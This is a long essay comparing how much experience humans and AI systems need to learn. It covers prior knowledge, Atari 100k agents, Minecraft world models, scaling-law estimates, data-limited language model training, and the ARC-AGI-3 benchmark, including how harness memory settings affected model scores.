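The size of the effect gives a rough idea of how much priors explain. In one simple game of this kind, people needed about 3,000 key presses and the curiosity program needed about 4 million, or 1,300 times as many. If hiding the cues slowed people elevenfold in that game too, the gap would shrink to about 120 times. Priors may also explain some of this large remaining gap, because players of the masked game still knew how to steer a figure with the arrow keys, that objects persist when nobody touches them, and that pressing the same key usually does the same thing. However, the masked screens were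 also harder to see and remember, so some of the extra time may reflect clutter rather than lost knowledge. The experiment sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of the gap that comes from priors, but it makes a share of zero very hard to believe.

### Writing priors in

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues ran the opposite experiment in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021), giving a program what people already know. The program starts with the assumptions that a game consists of objects of various kinds, that some objects move by themselves, that something may happen when two objects touch, and that winning depends on making certain things appear or disappear. It has to learn the rules of each particular game. As it plays, it updates the probabilities of many possible rules, such as "touching a red square kills the player"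 or "touching a red square removes it". It tries to touch objects whose effects are still uncertain, and plans its moves using the rules that are currently most probable.

On 90 games in the style of old Atari titles, the program learned about as quickly as people did, in minutes of play. Standard deep-learning programs needed far more play, often thousands of times as much. So for these games, the gap nearly disappears once a program has suitable assumptions, and closing it doesn't require a biological way of learning.

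The objection is that the researchers wrote the program's assumptions by hand. They also gave it a list of objects and their positions, whereas a deep-learning program usually has to work from the pixels on the screen. The assumptions were written in a language much like the one used to write the games, so the right rules were always among the program's hypotheses. A person's assumptions apply as well to kitchens and conversations as to games, and nobody knows how to write all of those down. The experiment supports the claim that good prior assumptions make learning fast, but not the further claim that deep learning can acquire them efficiently.

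The main dispute is over how people acquired the prior knowledge that helps them learn quickly. A four-year-old, after 16,000 waking hours, understands that dropped cups fall, that people have intentions and that a hidden toy still exists. If most of this knowledge came from the child's own experience, the child learned it very efficiently, and that early learning still needs explaining. If most of it is inherited, the child's method of learning may not be unusually efficient. Counts of the words and sensory data a child receives can't settle the question, because they don't measure what the child was born with.

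One approach is to bring both learners to a similar starting point before testing them. In *On Sample Efficiency in Artificial and Biological Agents*, Prinster (2019) designed a comparison in which people and programs first go through learning stages intended to even out their prior knowledge, then attempt tasks that each call on a different aspect of intelligence. But an adult arrives with decades of learning that no preliminary stage can remove. For language models, an alternative is to accept the person's prior learning and count the model's samples only after pretraining.

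### The cost of one more skill

This part of Dwarkesh's argument largely holds up even after counting what people get from evolution and childhood. If pretraining on trillions of tokens only gives a model the equivalent of that background, the model should then learn a new skill with about as little training as an educated adult needs. Dwarkesh says it doesn't. An educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred professors, but he says a pretrained model needs the equivalent. To make models good at tidying up Word documents, data companies hire specialists to convert old files into polished ones. He compares this with a student who needs decades of courses, hundreds of teachers and millions of exercises to learn the same job.

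His other example is weaker. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations haven't produced robots that can do complex, open-ended work. But as in the driving example, the human operator starts with an advantage, because they have used a pair of hands since infancy and no robot program has had comparable preparation.

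The programming case is fairer, because pretraining includes a vast amount of code. The experiment with 13 trainable numbers also supports Dwarkesh here. The model made about 205,000 attempts at problems during training, and it may have learned largely a habit of writing longer solutions, which a student could pick up from one remark by a teacher.

A model can also follow such a remark through in-context learning. By that measure, the amount of data a model needs to add a skill is already close to what a person needs for many small skills. Dwarkesh's hundred professors supply enough variety for the model to do the job without instructions, to a professional standard, for any company that might ask. A person who learns to format documents in one office learns only that office's house style. Some of the difference in data therefore reflects the level and breadth of the skill, and his evidence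 from job advertisements can't separate that part from the rest.

People and models differ more clearly in what they retain after a lesson. A person who has read a software manual still remembers it next week, and gets better at using the software with practice. Reading the manual doesn't change a model's weights, so the next session begins without the lesson unless something outside the model saves it. Making the skill permanent takes further training, which requires hired experts and many thousands of attempts.

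## Replacing experience with computation and size

A developer who can't afford more experts or more attempts can use more computation to learn from the experience already collected. A program can train on the same events many times, practise inside a learned model of its world, or search through the likely results of a move before making it. The developer can also build a larger network, which usually needs less data to reach the same performance. If these substitutes worked well enough, the gap in sample efficiency between people and machines would mostly reflect how developers spend their money, and closing it wouldn't require a new method of learning.

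### Replay, practice and search

Replay, or training again on stored moves, is the simplest substitute for new experience. DQN stored its past moves and updated its network once for every four new ones. BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster"), a 2023 program, does best with eight updates per move, 32 times as many. Updating this often on only a few hours of play can make a network learn patterns that occurred in those hours by chance. BBF therefore periodically resets part of its network and relearns from the stored moves, as *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) explains.

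A world model goes further, because it lets a program practise on events that never happened. *Simulus* (Cohen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent (a program that acts) that learns to play entirely from imagined games. It plays the real game for a short time, trains a world model on that play, practises inside the model, and repeats. The agent can become only as good as the model allows, so it also gets a bonus for going where the model's predictions are uncertain, measured by how much four separate predictors' predictions of what will happen next differ. Performance fell sharply when Cohen and colleagues removed the bonus, even though it could have led the agent to waste scarce moves on parts of a game that don't matter.

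Search uses the world model when the agent chooses an action. The best-known agent of this kind is EfficientZero V2, which Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) developed from DeepMind's MuZero. EfficientZero V2 repeats five steps during training.

1. The agent compresses the latest screen into a list of numbers, called a state.
2. It picks several candidate moves and imagines what would follow each one. A learned model predicts the next state and the reward, and another network estimates the score still to come. The agent drops the weaker candidates, looks again at the stronger ones, and continues until one is left.
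3. It plays that move in the real game and stores the screen, the move and the reward. Only this step uses up a sample.
4. It draws a batch of stored moments, many of them old, and searches again from each one with its current networks. An old moment therefore provides an up-to-date estimate of which moves were good and how much the position was worth.
5. It adjusts all the networks to reduce the total error

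   L = λ1 L_reward + λ2 L_policy + λ3 L_value + λ4 L_state.

L_reward is the error in the predicted reward, and L_value is the error in the estimated future score. L_policy is the difference between the moves the agent favours before searching and those it favours afterwards, so reducing it helps the agent find good moves sooner next time. L_state is the difference between the state the model predicted and the one computed from the screen that followed. The λs set how much each error counts.

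L_state matters a great deal when samples are few. Most moves in a game bring no reward, but every move brings a new screen, so every sample can correct the world model. On the same test of two hours' play, MuZero, which has no such term, reached 23 percent of the human level on the median game. The first EfficientZero reached 109 percent, but it made two other changes besides adding the term, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of the term's benefit.

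Searching again in step 4 works only if the world model is good, since searching with a bad model gives poor results for old moves as well as new ones. Wang and colleagues therefore use the rewards the agent received, instead of rewards predicted by the model, early in training and for recent moves.

### Two hours of Atari

The Atari test mentioned earlier, which allows 100,000 steps or about two hours of play per game, is called Atari 100k and covers 26 games. Researchers put the games on a common scale with the human-normalised score,

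(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score),

so that random play gets 0 and the human reference gets 1. The reference scores come from the 2015 study that introduced DQN, as *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) notes. In that study, a professional games tester practised each game for about two hours. The person and the program therefore had similar amounts of practice at the game itself, though the tester also brought a lifetime of other knowledge.

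A system can have a human-normalised score above 1 without mastering the game. The human tester averaged 30.5 points at *Breakout*, where the maximum is 864. EfficientZero V2 scored 400, less than half the maximum, which gives it a human-normalised score of 13.8.

The table gives averages over the 26 games. The figures for DyMoDreamer and for DIAMOND, an agent that practises inside a model producing detailed images, come from *DyMoDreamer* (2025). The others come from Wang and colleagues.

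| Program | Year | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 2023 | 1.12 | 0.49 |
| BBF | 2023 | 2.25 | 0.92 |
| DIAMOND | 2024 | 1.46 | 0.37 |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | 2.43 | 1.29 |
| DyMoDreamer | 2025 | 1.57 | 0.71 |

EfficientZero V2's mean score of 2.43 is more than twice the human level, but five games (*Breakout*, *Demon Attack*, *Asterix*, *Krull* and *Boxing*) supply about two-thirds of the total. It beat the human score on 15 of the 26 games. On *Private Eye*, it scored about 100 points, barely above random play, while the tester scored 70,000.

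The median prevents a few huge scores from dominating, but it ignores how bad the bad results are. EfficientZero V2 fell short of the human score on 11 games, and its median would be the same if it had scored nothing at all on any of them. The two averages can also rank programs differently. DIAMOND beats DreamerV3 on the mean and loses to it on the median. (Recalculating from the individual game scores that Wang and colleagues report gives a mean of 2.68 and a median of 1.23, so even the printed averages are approximate.)

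A common compromise is the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the results and averages the rest. EfficientZero V2's interquartile mean is about 1.3 when calculated from its average score in each game. This is probably the fairest single figure, but it also hides the result on *Private Eye*.

Average scores have improved more slowly since 2024 than the number of new programs suggests. In July 2025, *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* still named EfficientZero V2 as the best performer. Simulus was the first agent to reach a human-level median score by practising in a world model without searching before each move, and it beat the human score on 13 games. Feigenbaum and colleagues' best program, which has no world model to practise in, reached an interquartile mean of 0.96. *NASDAQ* (2026) reports a mean of 0.93 for its method,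 below the 1.25 it lists for DreamerV3. Most of these researchers were trying to avoid the computation that search requires, so their results don't show that EfficientZero V2 is close to a limit.

The programs' failures on individual games show the limits of extra computation more clearly than their average scores do. According to the LessWrong reply to Byrnes, the human score beats every program in Wang and colleagues' table on nine of the games. Most of these require a long series of correct moves before any reward, or a thorough search of a large maze. In *Freeway*, a player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores only on reaching the other side. Random moves almost never get it across, and EfficientZero V2 scored zero. Extra computation can't help a program that has never received a reward, because there is no success to replay and a world model trained on the same play can't learn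 that the reward exists.

Tuning can also use experience that the score leaves out. *Reason to Play* (2026) trained EfficientZero V2 for comparison with human players. For each combination of game and player group, it tried 256 configurations, which varied the learning rate, the amount of search and even the random seed. If each trial lasted 100,000 Atari steps, 256 trials would take about 20 days of play to find a configuration that learns in two hours. The study stopped weak configurations early, so the total playing time was lower. The original EfficientZero V2 used one shared configuration, which makes its Atari scores more convincing.

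### Diamonds from recordings

In *Minecraft*, a player must gather wood, make tools, mine stone and iron, and make better tools before digging up a diamond. Experienced players take about 20 minutes, or about 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes an agent called Dreamer 4 that was trained to do this without playing the game during training.

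Dreamer 4 learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, including the players' mouse and keyboard actions. It first learned to predict the next video frames from earlier frames and actions. It then learned to imitate the players on 20 tasks and to predict when a task had been completed. Finally, it practised by RL inside its own predictions, starting from moments in the recordings, and performed better than it had by imitation alone.

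Hafner and colleagues tested their agent in 1,000 new worlds, for an hour each. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90 percent of them, an iron pickaxe in 29 percent, and found a diamond in 0.7 percent. An agent built on Google's Gemma 3 model, which only imitated the players, made an iron pickaxe in 11 percent. OpenAI's earlier agent did worse than either, although it had trained on 270,000 hours of video, about a hundred times as much as Hafner's agent.

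Dreamer 4 obtained seven diamonds in 1,000 hours, or one every 143 hours, which is about 430 times slower than an experienced player. It also learned from 2,541 hours of other people's play and followed a fixed list of subgoals that the researchers supplied. Dreamer 4 shows that an agent can improve on its demonstrations through imagined practice, but its sample efficiency was not human-like.

Its predecessor, DreamerV3, learned to find diamonds without recordings of human play. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), every DreamerV3 agent found one within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours at the game's 20 steps a second. That is fewer hours than Dreamer 4 watched, but DreamerV3 played an easier version of the game, in which blocks broke faster and a single command could make a tool.

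In another experiment, which may matter more for robots, Hafner and colleagues trained the world model on all the video but gave it the players' actions for only 100 hours of it. By one measure of image quality, its predictions of what an action would do were 85 percent as good as those of a model trained with all the actions, and by another they were equally good. If this holds outside *Minecraft*, a robot could learn most of its world model from ordinary video and need only a little experience with its own body. However, Dreamer 4 bases its predictions on only the last 9.6 seconds, and objects in the imagined player's inventory sometimes change by themselves.

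### Does rehearsal count as experience?

Imagined games are not samples under the definition used so far, because nothing new reaches the learner from outside. Byrnes thinks this makes the definition a poor guide to how people and machines differ. His example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and similar games, which he says trained on 40 million games against itself. He would find it interesting if someone showed that AlphaZero needed only 100 games with an outside simulator to learn the rules, and could have played the other 39,999,900 "in its head". But he would still regard the 40 million as an important fact about the system.

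Byrnes adds that when people rehearse, the rehearsal takes the place of new experience, because someone who plays through a chess game in their head notices little of their surroundings. He accepts that replay and imagined practice are useful to engineers with plenty of computing power and little data, but he considers them somewhat off-topic in a comparison between people and current AI.

A commenter in the same discussion asked whether people might do most of their mental simulation unconsciously and orders of magnitude faster than real time. If so, the human total would also be far larger than it looks. Byrnes finds this implausible. There is some evidence of fast replay in animals. In *Memory of Sequential Experience in the Hippocampus during Slow Wave Sleep* (2002), Albert Lee and Matthew Wilson found that cells in sleeping rats repeated the sequence of a recent run about 20 times faster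 than the rats had run it, but only in separate bursts of about a tenth of a second.

Suppose, very generously, that a person replayed experience at 20 times real speed throughout eight hours of sleep, gaining 160 hours of practice a night. EfficientZero V2 simulates 32 states per decision in its robot-control tests. At that rate, choosing 100,000 Atari moves would take 3.2 million simulated steps, or about 59 hours of play, which fits easily into one such night. (The repeated searches in step 4 would add much more.) But AlphaZero's 40 million chess games, at ten minutes each, come to about 760 years of play, which would take 114 years of such nights. Unconscious rehearsal might therefore explain how people keep up with programs that use a modest amount of simulated practice, but it can't plausibly match the amount AlphaZero used.

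Counting only real experience makes sense for anyone training a robot, because real falls can break parts and imagined ones only use electricity. But Byrnes has the better case on whether machines learn by a worse method, because a learner that needs millions of imagined games is slow to turn what it knows into skill. A developer with enough chips can make up for that slowness with more computation, so it would limit progress only where nobody can build a world model good enough to practise in.

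### How much data a larger model can save

People may also need fewer samples because their brains are larger than any artificial network. The LessWrong reply to Byrnes estimates that the brain has about 150 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, compared with a rumoured 10 trillion weights in Anthropic's Claude Mythos. It argues that because short lives limit how much data a brain can learn from, evolution produced a very large network that learns from very little.

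A formula for language models allows a rough calculation of how much this could explain. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted their results with

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α shrinks as the model grows, and B/D^β shrinks as the data grow. Researchers usually name the formula after Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights that Hoffmann and colleagues trained afterwards to test the best size they had estimated from smaller models.

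The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D. For a fixed amount of computation, the loss is lowest when a small percentage increase in N would help exactly as much as the same percentage increase in D, which happens when

α A/N^α = β B/D^β.

At this point A/N^α is β/α times as large as B/D^β, so together they add (1 + β/α) B/D^β to the loss. If N now grows without limit, A/N^α disappears. The data term can then rise to fill the whole amount without making the loss any worse. Writing D′ for the smaller amount of data that now suffices,

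B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) B/D^β,

and therefore

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β).

With the original exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, this comes to about 8.5. *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found problems with the fit and estimated exponents of about 0.35 and 0.37, which give about 7. The same formula, applied to finite models, shows that most of the saving comes early.

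| Increase in model size | Reduction in data, original fit | Reduction in data, corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.7 times | 3.5 times |
| 30 times | 4.9 times | 4.5 times |
| 100 times | 6.0 times | 5.3 times |
| Unlimited | 8.5 times | 7.1 times |

If a synapse counts as one weight, the brain is 15 to 30 times the size of a frontier model, depending on whose estimates we use. By this formula, that difference in size would reduce the data needed by a factor of only four or five. Dwarkesh rounds the reduction for an infinitely large model up to about ten, but he thinks people are thousands to millions of times more sample-efficient than current models. That would still leave a gap of at least a hundred times, so he concludes that people are on a different scaling curve.

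The derivation starts from a model of the best size for its computation, but many models are made smaller than that so that they cost less to run. Meta trained the smallest Llama 3.1 model, with 8 billion weights, on about 15 trillion tokens. Its size limits it much more than its data does. By the same formula, a model of unlimited size could match it with 50 to 170 times less data, depending on the fit. For a model with 5 trillion weights and 100 trillion tokens, which is closer to Dwarkesh's picture of the frontier, the reduction is between 3 and 8 times. Size is therefore a good explanation of why a small network in a car needs so much data, but a weak explanation of why the largest language models do.

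The formula also describes training that goes through the data only once, and the calculation applies it far outside the range it was fitted to. The largest model used in the fit had about 16 billion weights, or around one for every 9,000 synapses in the brain. The smallest training runs used about 5 billion tokens, nearly 20 times the number of words a person encounters by adulthood. Nobody knows whether the formula holds for a model that much larger trained on that much less data.

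A deeper problem is that the formula compares learners at equal loss. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (2022), by Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, found that people predicted the next token worse than even fairly small language models did. If a person never reaches a frontier model's loss, there is no figure for how much data a person needs to reach it. Dwarkesh is probably right that people don't lie on the Chinchilla curve, but one reason is that they don't learn to do what the curve measures. The calculation therefore doesn't measure how many times more efficient people are at what they do learn.

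The comparison of synapses with weights is also uncertain. The LessWrong reply cites an experiment in which imitating a single brain cell took an artificial network of five to eight layers, so a synapse may be equivalent to more than one weight. But much of a cell's complexity may not contribute to useful computation. Byrnes rejects the large-brain explanation, though he concedes that it is coherent and popular. Among other differences, brains keep learning throughout life, and their circuits look nothing like the layers of a language model.

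Adding weights doesn't always save data, either. DreamerV3 needed less play as its developers enlarged it. But when Feigenbaum and colleagues increased BBF from 39 million weights to about 210 million and changed nothing else, its interquartile mean on Atari 100k fell from 0.84 to 0.72, probably because the larger network overfitted. Using five networks of the original size, each with its own store of past moves, and averaging their estimates raised the score to 0.96. The five networks took about 8 times the computation of one, while the single large network took 14 times. When data is scarce, extra weights can help more in several moderately sized networks, whose errors partly cancel, than in one large network.

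### Training language models on limited text

Developers of language models have had little reason to use less text, because collecting more was usually cheaper than using more computation to learn from the same text. Researchers are now measuring how far extra computation could reduce the amount of text needed, in case the supply of text runs short while computing power keeps growing.

Repeating the text is the easiest method. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) found that training on a collection four times was nearly as good as training once on four times as much text. Further passes helped less and less. In their fitted formula, even unlimited repetition is worth no more than about 16 times the original collection. That factor can't simply be multiplied by the saving from a larger model, because large models overfit repeated text sooner.

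In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tried to control this overfitting. They trained models on 200 million tokens, about three-quarters of Dwarkesh's count of the words a person meets by adulthood. The best setting for weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero and discourages memorising, was about 30 times the usual one. They also averaged the predictions of several separately trained models, as Feigenbaum and colleagues did with Atari. Using all their methods together, they estimated that they could match their baseline with 5.17 times less data. No training run achieved this figure, which they got by extrapolating to unlimited model size and an unlimited number of models. But a single model one-eighth the size of an ensemble, trained to imitate it, kept 83 percent of the ensemble's benefit, so most of the extra computation is needed to train the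 model, not to use it.

Yang and colleagues' *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* (2025) generates new training text from existing text. They found pairs of related documents in a collection and trained a model to write one from the other. They then used the model to generate new documents from the collection and added these to the training text. The idea is that two articles on the same subject together contain information that neither contains alone, and ordinary pretraining isn't designed to find such connections. The LessWrong reply to Byrnes reports tests with models of 3 and 6 billion weights and up to 1 trillion training tokens. The method achieved up to about 60 percent of the improvement in question answering that came from having 20 times as much original text. If that improvement grows with the logarithm of the amount of text, 60 percent of it is what about six times as much original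 text would give.

Useful training data need not come from people. The same essay describes an experiment by Lee and colleagues (2026) in which a model first learned to predict patterns on a grid whose cells changed according to hidden rules. After about 160 million tokens of these patterns, it learned ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster than a model trained from scratch. Using ten times as much web text in the first stage instead helped less. The patterns contain no facts about the world, so the model presumably learned a general way to work out rules from examples, a small artificial version of the head start that evolution may give a child.

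How much these savings help depends on the size of the gap between models and people. GPT-2's training text was about 33 times as large as an adult's experience of language, and a fivefold saving, if it carried over, would reduce that to about seven times. With the same saving, a model that would otherwise train on 40 trillion tokens would still use about 30,000 times as much text as a person.

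## Learning an unfamiliar game: the ARC-AGI-3 comparison

Figures like these measure the experience used to build a system. A user who gives a finished system a new task cares more about how much experience of that task it needs. For the Atari programs the two quantities are the same, because each program starts a game with random weights and learns everything from its two hours of play. A finished language model learns a new task in context, so an observer can count the samples it uses on that task from the first move.

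The most direct test of this kind is ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 puzzle games. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs AI benchmarks, released it in March 2026. The score depends on action efficiency, or how few moves a player needs in a new game compared with people playing it for the first time. In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation had hoped that this scoring would allow the first formal comparison of learning efficiency in people and AI.

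### Games without instructions

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Each game uses some of seven controls: five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so fast reactions don't help. The player has to discover the rules and what counts as winning by trying things. The first level is easy and introduces the basic idea, and later levels combine it with others. The 25 public games have 183 levels, or about seven each, according to *Schema* (2026), which tests a different AI system on them.

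The designers tried to remove the advantage of prior knowledge. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, the games contain no letters, numbers or pictures of familiar objects such as keys, and no conventions such as green for "go". A player needs only what psychologists call core knowledge: that objects persist and collide, that shapes have insides and outsides, that things may fall or bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. The games are meant to be hard to work out, but what is on the screen should be easy to see, unlike in the masked platform game described earlier.

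The foundation also checked that luck and repetition wouldn't help much. Random play should solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, except in the opening levels. The designers considered two games probably too alike if one program could solve both and was at least 50 percent shorter than two separate programs.

Anyone can play the 25 public games. The foundation keeps 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models and another 55 for a competition. These hidden games are harder and mostly use different mechanics, so a developer can't prepare for them simply by memorising the public ones. The official scores below are for the semi-private games.

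### What the human testers did

*Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes how ARC Prize tested 458 members of the public at a testing centre in San Francisco. Each person played a series of games for 90 minutes and received about $130, plus $5 for every game they solved. They had a single attempt at each game, which they had never seen before, because a second attempt would partly measure memory of the first. Staff asked players to wrap up after 20 minutes on a game and stopped them at 30. Half of all attempts lasted less than 7.4 minutes.

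Some games were much harder than others. All 10 people who tried r11l solved it, as did 6 of the 12 who tried tr87, but only 2 of the 14 who tried bp35 did. The published results for the public games add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42 percent. The rate for the hidden games is probably lower, since the foundation describes them as significantly harder for people too.

ARC Prize nevertheless says that humans can solve 100 percent of the games, meaning that for every game, at least two people independently completed all the levels on their first attempt. The figure doesn't mean that one person could solve them all, or that a typical person solves most of them. The foundation revised or dropped games that proved too hard, so the 100 percent figure partly reflects how it chose the games.

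The contrast between 100 percent for people and under 1 percent for AI encourages readers to compare the best of a group of people with a single model. A LessWrong user called momom2 calls the contrast "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose the measure to produce the result. That goes too far, because the foundation published its rule, and two successes among about ten strangers show that a game needs no special training.

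### How the score works

For each level a player completes,

level score = (h / a)²,

where a is the number of actions the player took and h is the number a reference person took. If the person took 10 actions, a player who takes 10 scores 100 percent, one who takes 20 scores 25 percent, and one who takes 100 scores 1 percent. Faster play can earn up to 115 percent on a level. A game's score is the average over its levels, with level 2 counting twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. Someone who completes only the first four levels of a five-level game can get at most 10/15, or 67 percent. The overall score is the average across games and can't exceed 100 percent.

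ARC Prize counts only moves in the game as actions, not reasoning, tool calls or retries inside the model, however long they take. The score therefore measures sample efficiency, with each move as one sample, rather than compute efficiency.

At first, h came from the second-best tester on each level. In April 2026 ARC Prize switched to the median among testers who completed the level, taking the slower of the two middle players when their number was even. It made the change because it had found a level where one lucky early choice decided who could finish in the fewest moves, so a single player's luck could set an unreasonable standard. Together with a rise in the cap from 100 to 115 percent, the change added only about half a percentage point to scores. Where just two or three people finished a level, the baseline stayed the same, because the second-best player is also the median under this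 rule.

Squaring the ratio makes it hard to tell from the overall score how much more experience a model needs than people do. A model scores 25 percent if it needs twice as many moves as people on every level, but also if it matches people exactly in a quarter of the games and completes no levels in the others. To limit costs, the foundation also stops a model when it has used five times the human number of moves on a level. A model that would have succeeded with six times the human number therefore gets zero for that level, as does one that would never have succeeded. This means a score near zero puts no upper limit on how much more experience a model needs.

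OpenAI applied the formula to the foundation's records of human play on the public games and estimated that the average tester scored 48 percent. OpenAI was disputing its own model's low score at the time, but the estimate is plausible because people solved those games in 42 percent of attempts and earned partial credit in many others.

### From under 1 percent to nearly 100

At release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best official score, 0.50 percent. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported that two newer models had scored below half a percent. Scores then rose quickly. The table includes two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each obtained with a different harness, the software that controls what a model sees and what it may keep between moves.

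| Month in 2026 | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | Standard | 0.43% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.78% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | Not stated | 97.46% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Not stated | 97.72% |
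| November | GPT-6.2 | Not stated | 100.00% |

The last three scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't include the harness. GPT-6's score there is 99.95 percent, which matches the Provider Adapter run, so the other scores near 100 percent probably come from similar set-ups.

Many smaller or cheaper models are still far behind. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in October. Inkling 2 Small, a November model from Thinking Machines, scored 2.55 percent, even though it scored 81.7 percent on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in which the solver infers a rule from a few fixed examples. Training on enormous amounts of text doesn't make every model quick to learn a new game.

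The rise still counts against the claim that the usual training method can't produce a fast learner. The newest models probably also come from pretraining and RL, so the same broad method likely produced both the models that failed in March and those that succeeded in September. The developers haven't published enough about their training to show which change caused the improvement.

### What each harness lets the model keep

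A game can take hundreds of moves, and the harness sends the model a new request for each one. The information the model has about earlier moves depends on what the harness includes in that request.

The Standard harness gives every model the same five-sentence prompt, which explains that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and that its whole reply will carry over to the next turn. The model can therefore write notes to itself and keep them throughout the game, but it can't keep the private reasoning it produces before each reply. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded this reasoning after every action, so the model had to interpret the game afresh each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, which is enough for at most about 42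 screens of 4,096 cells each.

The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features a developer has built for its own model. For Astra, it keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, in a form ARC Prize can't read. When the conversation gets too long, it uses compaction, which replaces older material with a summary instead of deleting it. The model's weights stay the same in both set-ups.

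OpenAI had tested these two features on GPT-5.6 Sol in July. Together they raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent and cut the text it produced to about a sixth. OpenAI had an interest in that result, but ARC Prize later ran Astra under both harnesses itself and found a larger improvement in percentage points.

With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 35.2 percent on the Standard harness and 96.7 percent on the Provider Adapter. The second figure is 34 points higher than Astra's best Standard score at maximum effort, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. If "none" really switches off private reasoning, preserving that reasoning can't explain the improvement at this setting, and better handling of the game's history is the more likely cause. ARC Prize didn't test the two features separately, so this is only an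 inference.

A popular comparison of Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent mixes results from different harnesses. On the Standard harness alone, the score rose from Sol's 7.8 percent to Astra's 62.7 percent, which is still a very large improvement in two months.

ARC Prize at first wanted to exclude special harnesses, because people can build their own understanding of a game into them. Researchers at Duke University had written one that raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a version of the game tr87, but the model scored 0 on another game, bp35, with or without it. By late July one outside team had reported 100 percent on all the public games with a custom harness, according to the *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, though ARC Prize doesn't verify those results.

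The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who designed the ARC tests and co-founded ARC Prize, accepts general settings that are available to every customer but rejects software built for the test using knowledge of the benchmark. He concedes that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but thinks this is acceptable if testers report the settings and costs. Allowing general settings seems right when comparing models with people, who don't forget their own reasoning after every move. The Standard harness is still the cleaner test for comparing models with each other.

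The same model weights can therefore have very different sample efficiency depending on what the surrounding software saves. The test result describes the model and that software together, whether or not notes and stored reasoning count as part of the learner.

### How Astra played

With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96.0 percent of levels. On average, it used 51.7 percent fewer actions per level, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. This makes it roughly twice as sample-efficient. On this task, people do not learn from far less experience than the best current systems, if experience is counted from the first move.

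Astra used expensive computation to do this. The run cost $17,332, or about $315 per game. ARC Prize estimates that human testers cost $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, and that the electricity equivalent to a tester's brain activity would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game. The score doesn't account for this difference in cost, which is appropriate if the aim is only to measure how much experience a learner needs.

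Astra kept notes on the position of objects, the rules it had inferred and its unfinished plans, in a shorthand it invented for each game. In one game with parts that can be lengthened, shortened and rotated, it wrote the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 refer to the colours of the parts. In another it recorded the turn number, the player's coordinates and direction, and what the player was carrying. These notes served as a world model, but Astra wrote them from a handful of observations, whereas EfficientZero V2 had to train a network on thousands of moves.

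ARC Prize also tried Astra in PRO-LONG, a separate set-up that lets a model write and run code. In tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote a program to find routes. It then added programs to model the rules of combat, predict where the patrols would go, and compare its predictions with what happened in the game. This is much closer to engineering than to ordinary play, and ARC Prize treats the results as the joint performance of the model and its tools. The scores in the table don't include these results.

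ARC Prize says that a leading model may fail to understand a game at all, but that once it does understand, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from AI, since even a model that solved a game might need far more exploration than a person. This was a reasonable expectation in 2025, when StochasticGoose won a preview competition with a score of 12.58 percent on three hidden games. It used RL to predict which actions would change the screen, and it made progress by trying a great many actions until something worked. ARC Prize says that such brute-force programs still need more moves than people.

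The limit on moves may exaggerate that pattern. The foundation stops a model at five times the human baseline, so a model that would need ten times the baseline to solve a game counts as a failure. The limit can't explain Astra's success, though, since Astra typically finished in about half the human baseline.

### How fair the comparison is to people

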